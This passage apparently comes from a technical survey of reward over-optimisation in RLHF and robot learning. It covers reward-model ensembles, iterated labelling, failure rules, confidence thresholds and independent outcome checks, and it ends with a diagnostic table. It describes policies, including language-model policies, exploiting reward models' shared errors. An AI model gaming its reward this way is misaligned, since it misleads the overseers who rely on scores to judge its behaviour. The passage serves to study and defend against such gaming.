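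An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same rollout. If they learned from different data or started from different random weights, some of their errors will differ, and disagreement is a warning that the score may be wrong. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining the scores are cases or approximations of one formula:

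$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average is over the possible scores $r$. Suppose three models score a rollout 3, 3 and 0. With $\beta=100$ the combined score is 1.99, almost the same as the mean of 2. With $\beta=1$ it is 1.00, close to the mean minus half the variance, and with $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.11, close to the lowest score. A rollout that all three models score 1.9 keeps that score for any $\beta$, so a cautious setting favours it.

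Experiments with language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) support this caution. When the system picked the best of many answers, using the ensemble's lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between its reward models prevented visible over-optimisation. Using the mean score still led to over-optimisation when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. With PPO, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to remove it completely.

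The main weakness of ensembles is that their members can share an error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but the policy could still exploit mistakes that all the members made. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble whose members share a bias leads to the policy that is best for the biased average score, so adding members doesn't help.

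In the drawer task, for example, Robometer and RoboReward both scored wrong-object failures well above average, even though they were developed separately. Their mean score would be 0.78 for these failures and about 0.56 for all rollouts, so the check would still predict an increase.

Running several large models on every rollout also takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one language reward model with three output layers worked about as well as three full models. Extra output layers would be easy to add to the reward model of Torne and colleagues, but all of them would lack any information that its frozen vision encoder fails to capture.

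### New labels between rounds

People can correct shared errors by judging the current policy's behaviour. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this on a small language model over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, a larger reward model stood in for human annotators and compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 prompts. They then trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again.

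Over-optimisation decreased with each round but never disappeared, and most methods improved little after the third. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds and starting each round from the original policy worked best. Policies that started from an over-optimised one often failed to recover. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although combining them helped more when the models were larger.

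Torne and colleagues' method also adds each round's judgements to the earlier ones and updates the list of criteria. For toast, watching about 300 pairs of 20-second rollouts side by side takes about 1.7 hours per round, plus the time to answer. The same number of pairs for folding shorts would take more than five hours. The robot also has to produce the new rollouts.

*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces this annotation work by asking people to label about 100 rollouts only once, before the robot starts to improve without further labels. Success rose from 58% to 100% at folding shorts and from 50% to 90% at cleaning a whiteboard. However, the labelled rollouts came from the weakest policy, and the reward model learned to predict progress. That may be enough for completing a task, but people have no chance to object to a habit that appears later, such as slapping the cloth onto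 the table.

A small annotation budget would be more useful if annotators reviewed both the highest-scoring rollouts and a random sample in every round. The highest-scoring rollouts show what training is about to reinforce, and the random sample shows how common each problem is.

### Hard failure rules

A rule can cancel the reward for behaviour that is unacceptable however well the robot does otherwise, as *CLIFT*'s hard failures do for single frames. But the rule also has to allow good behaviour. Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward whenever the robot moved an object not named in the task by more than 1 mm. Of the starting policy's 88 successes in the drawer task, 85 broke this rule because the robot had nudged another drawer. After training, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts. Counting how many good rollouts break a proposed rule would reveal this problem before training.

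Confidence thresholds have a different weakness, which is that they work only when the model is less sure about its mistakes. In *VLAW*, a VLM that judged success with a yes or no was too optimistic, and accepting a rollout only if the VLM gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false successes. But in the restricted form of drawer training, Robometer gave a success probability above 0.6 to 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes, so a threshold would have favoured the wrong drawer.

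Where a robot could cause physical harm, it is safer to restrict its movement directly. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) warn in *SOLE-R1* that a policy can still exploit their reward model in unfamiliar situations, and that real robots need external constraints and monitoring. For example, the control software could limit the arm's speed whenever it holds a knife, regardless of how much reward the policy would get for moving faster.

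### Outcome measures outside the training loop

Every defence described so far can fail unnoticed unless something other than the reward model measures the result. Schroeder and colleagues compared reward models' estimates of success with true success in 40 tasks that robots learned from scratch. If estimated success is high and true success is low, the policy is exploiting the reward. If both are low, the reward is probably too weak or noisy to learn from. General models such as GPT-5 mostly failed in the first way, while the researchers' own reward model failed more often in the second. Its remaining errors included missing brief events and misjudging partly hidden objects, both of which matter if a robot swings a knife past a guest for half a second.

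For a VLM that writes answers or plans, Yao and colleagues similarly track the gap between the reward and an independent judgement, and failures that have started to earn a reward.

Measuring only task success misses unwanted behaviour in attempts that succeed. Even a count of wrong-object failures leaves out attempts in which the robot opens both drawers, because those attempts count as successes. When Luo and colleagues counted every attempt in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer, the rate rose by 15.7 points after Robometer training and by 5.0 points after training on completion. Evaluators should likewise count dropped plates in both successful and failed rollouts.

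Small tests can fail to detect even large changes. In an earlier experiment on the Franka arm, with 40 attempts per policy, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after Robometer training, but the difference could have been due to chance. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used only 20 attempts per policy, but made the comparison fairer by running them blind, in random order and from matched starting positions.

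Sensors can measure speed or a drawer's position, but people have to judge most open-ended criteria. A sensible test would show them pairs of rollouts, one from the old policy and one from the new, without saying which is which. They would compare each pair on every named criterion and could also note anything else that bothered them. Developers should keep these judgements out of the reward model's training data. If they later train on them, they will need a new test for the next policy.

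### Symptoms and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises but true success stays low | The reward model reports success too early or relies on the wrong cue | Watch the highest-scoring rollouts and retrain the reward model on these failures |
| Both the reward and success stay low | The reward is too weak or noisy | Score progress more often, or start from a better policy |
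| Success rises along with one kind of harm | The harmful rollouts score above the attempts they replace | Compare average scores by outcome, then change the reward |
| Success rises and then falls while the reward keeps rising | Bad rollouts get the highest scores | Return to an earlier policy and collect labels on the later one's rollouts |
| A criterion's score rises but blind reviewers see no improvement | The reward model is tracking something else, or the behaviour has moved beyond its training data | Collect new judgements on that criterion |
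| Several reward models agree with each other but not with people | They share an error | Add examples of the error instead of more models |
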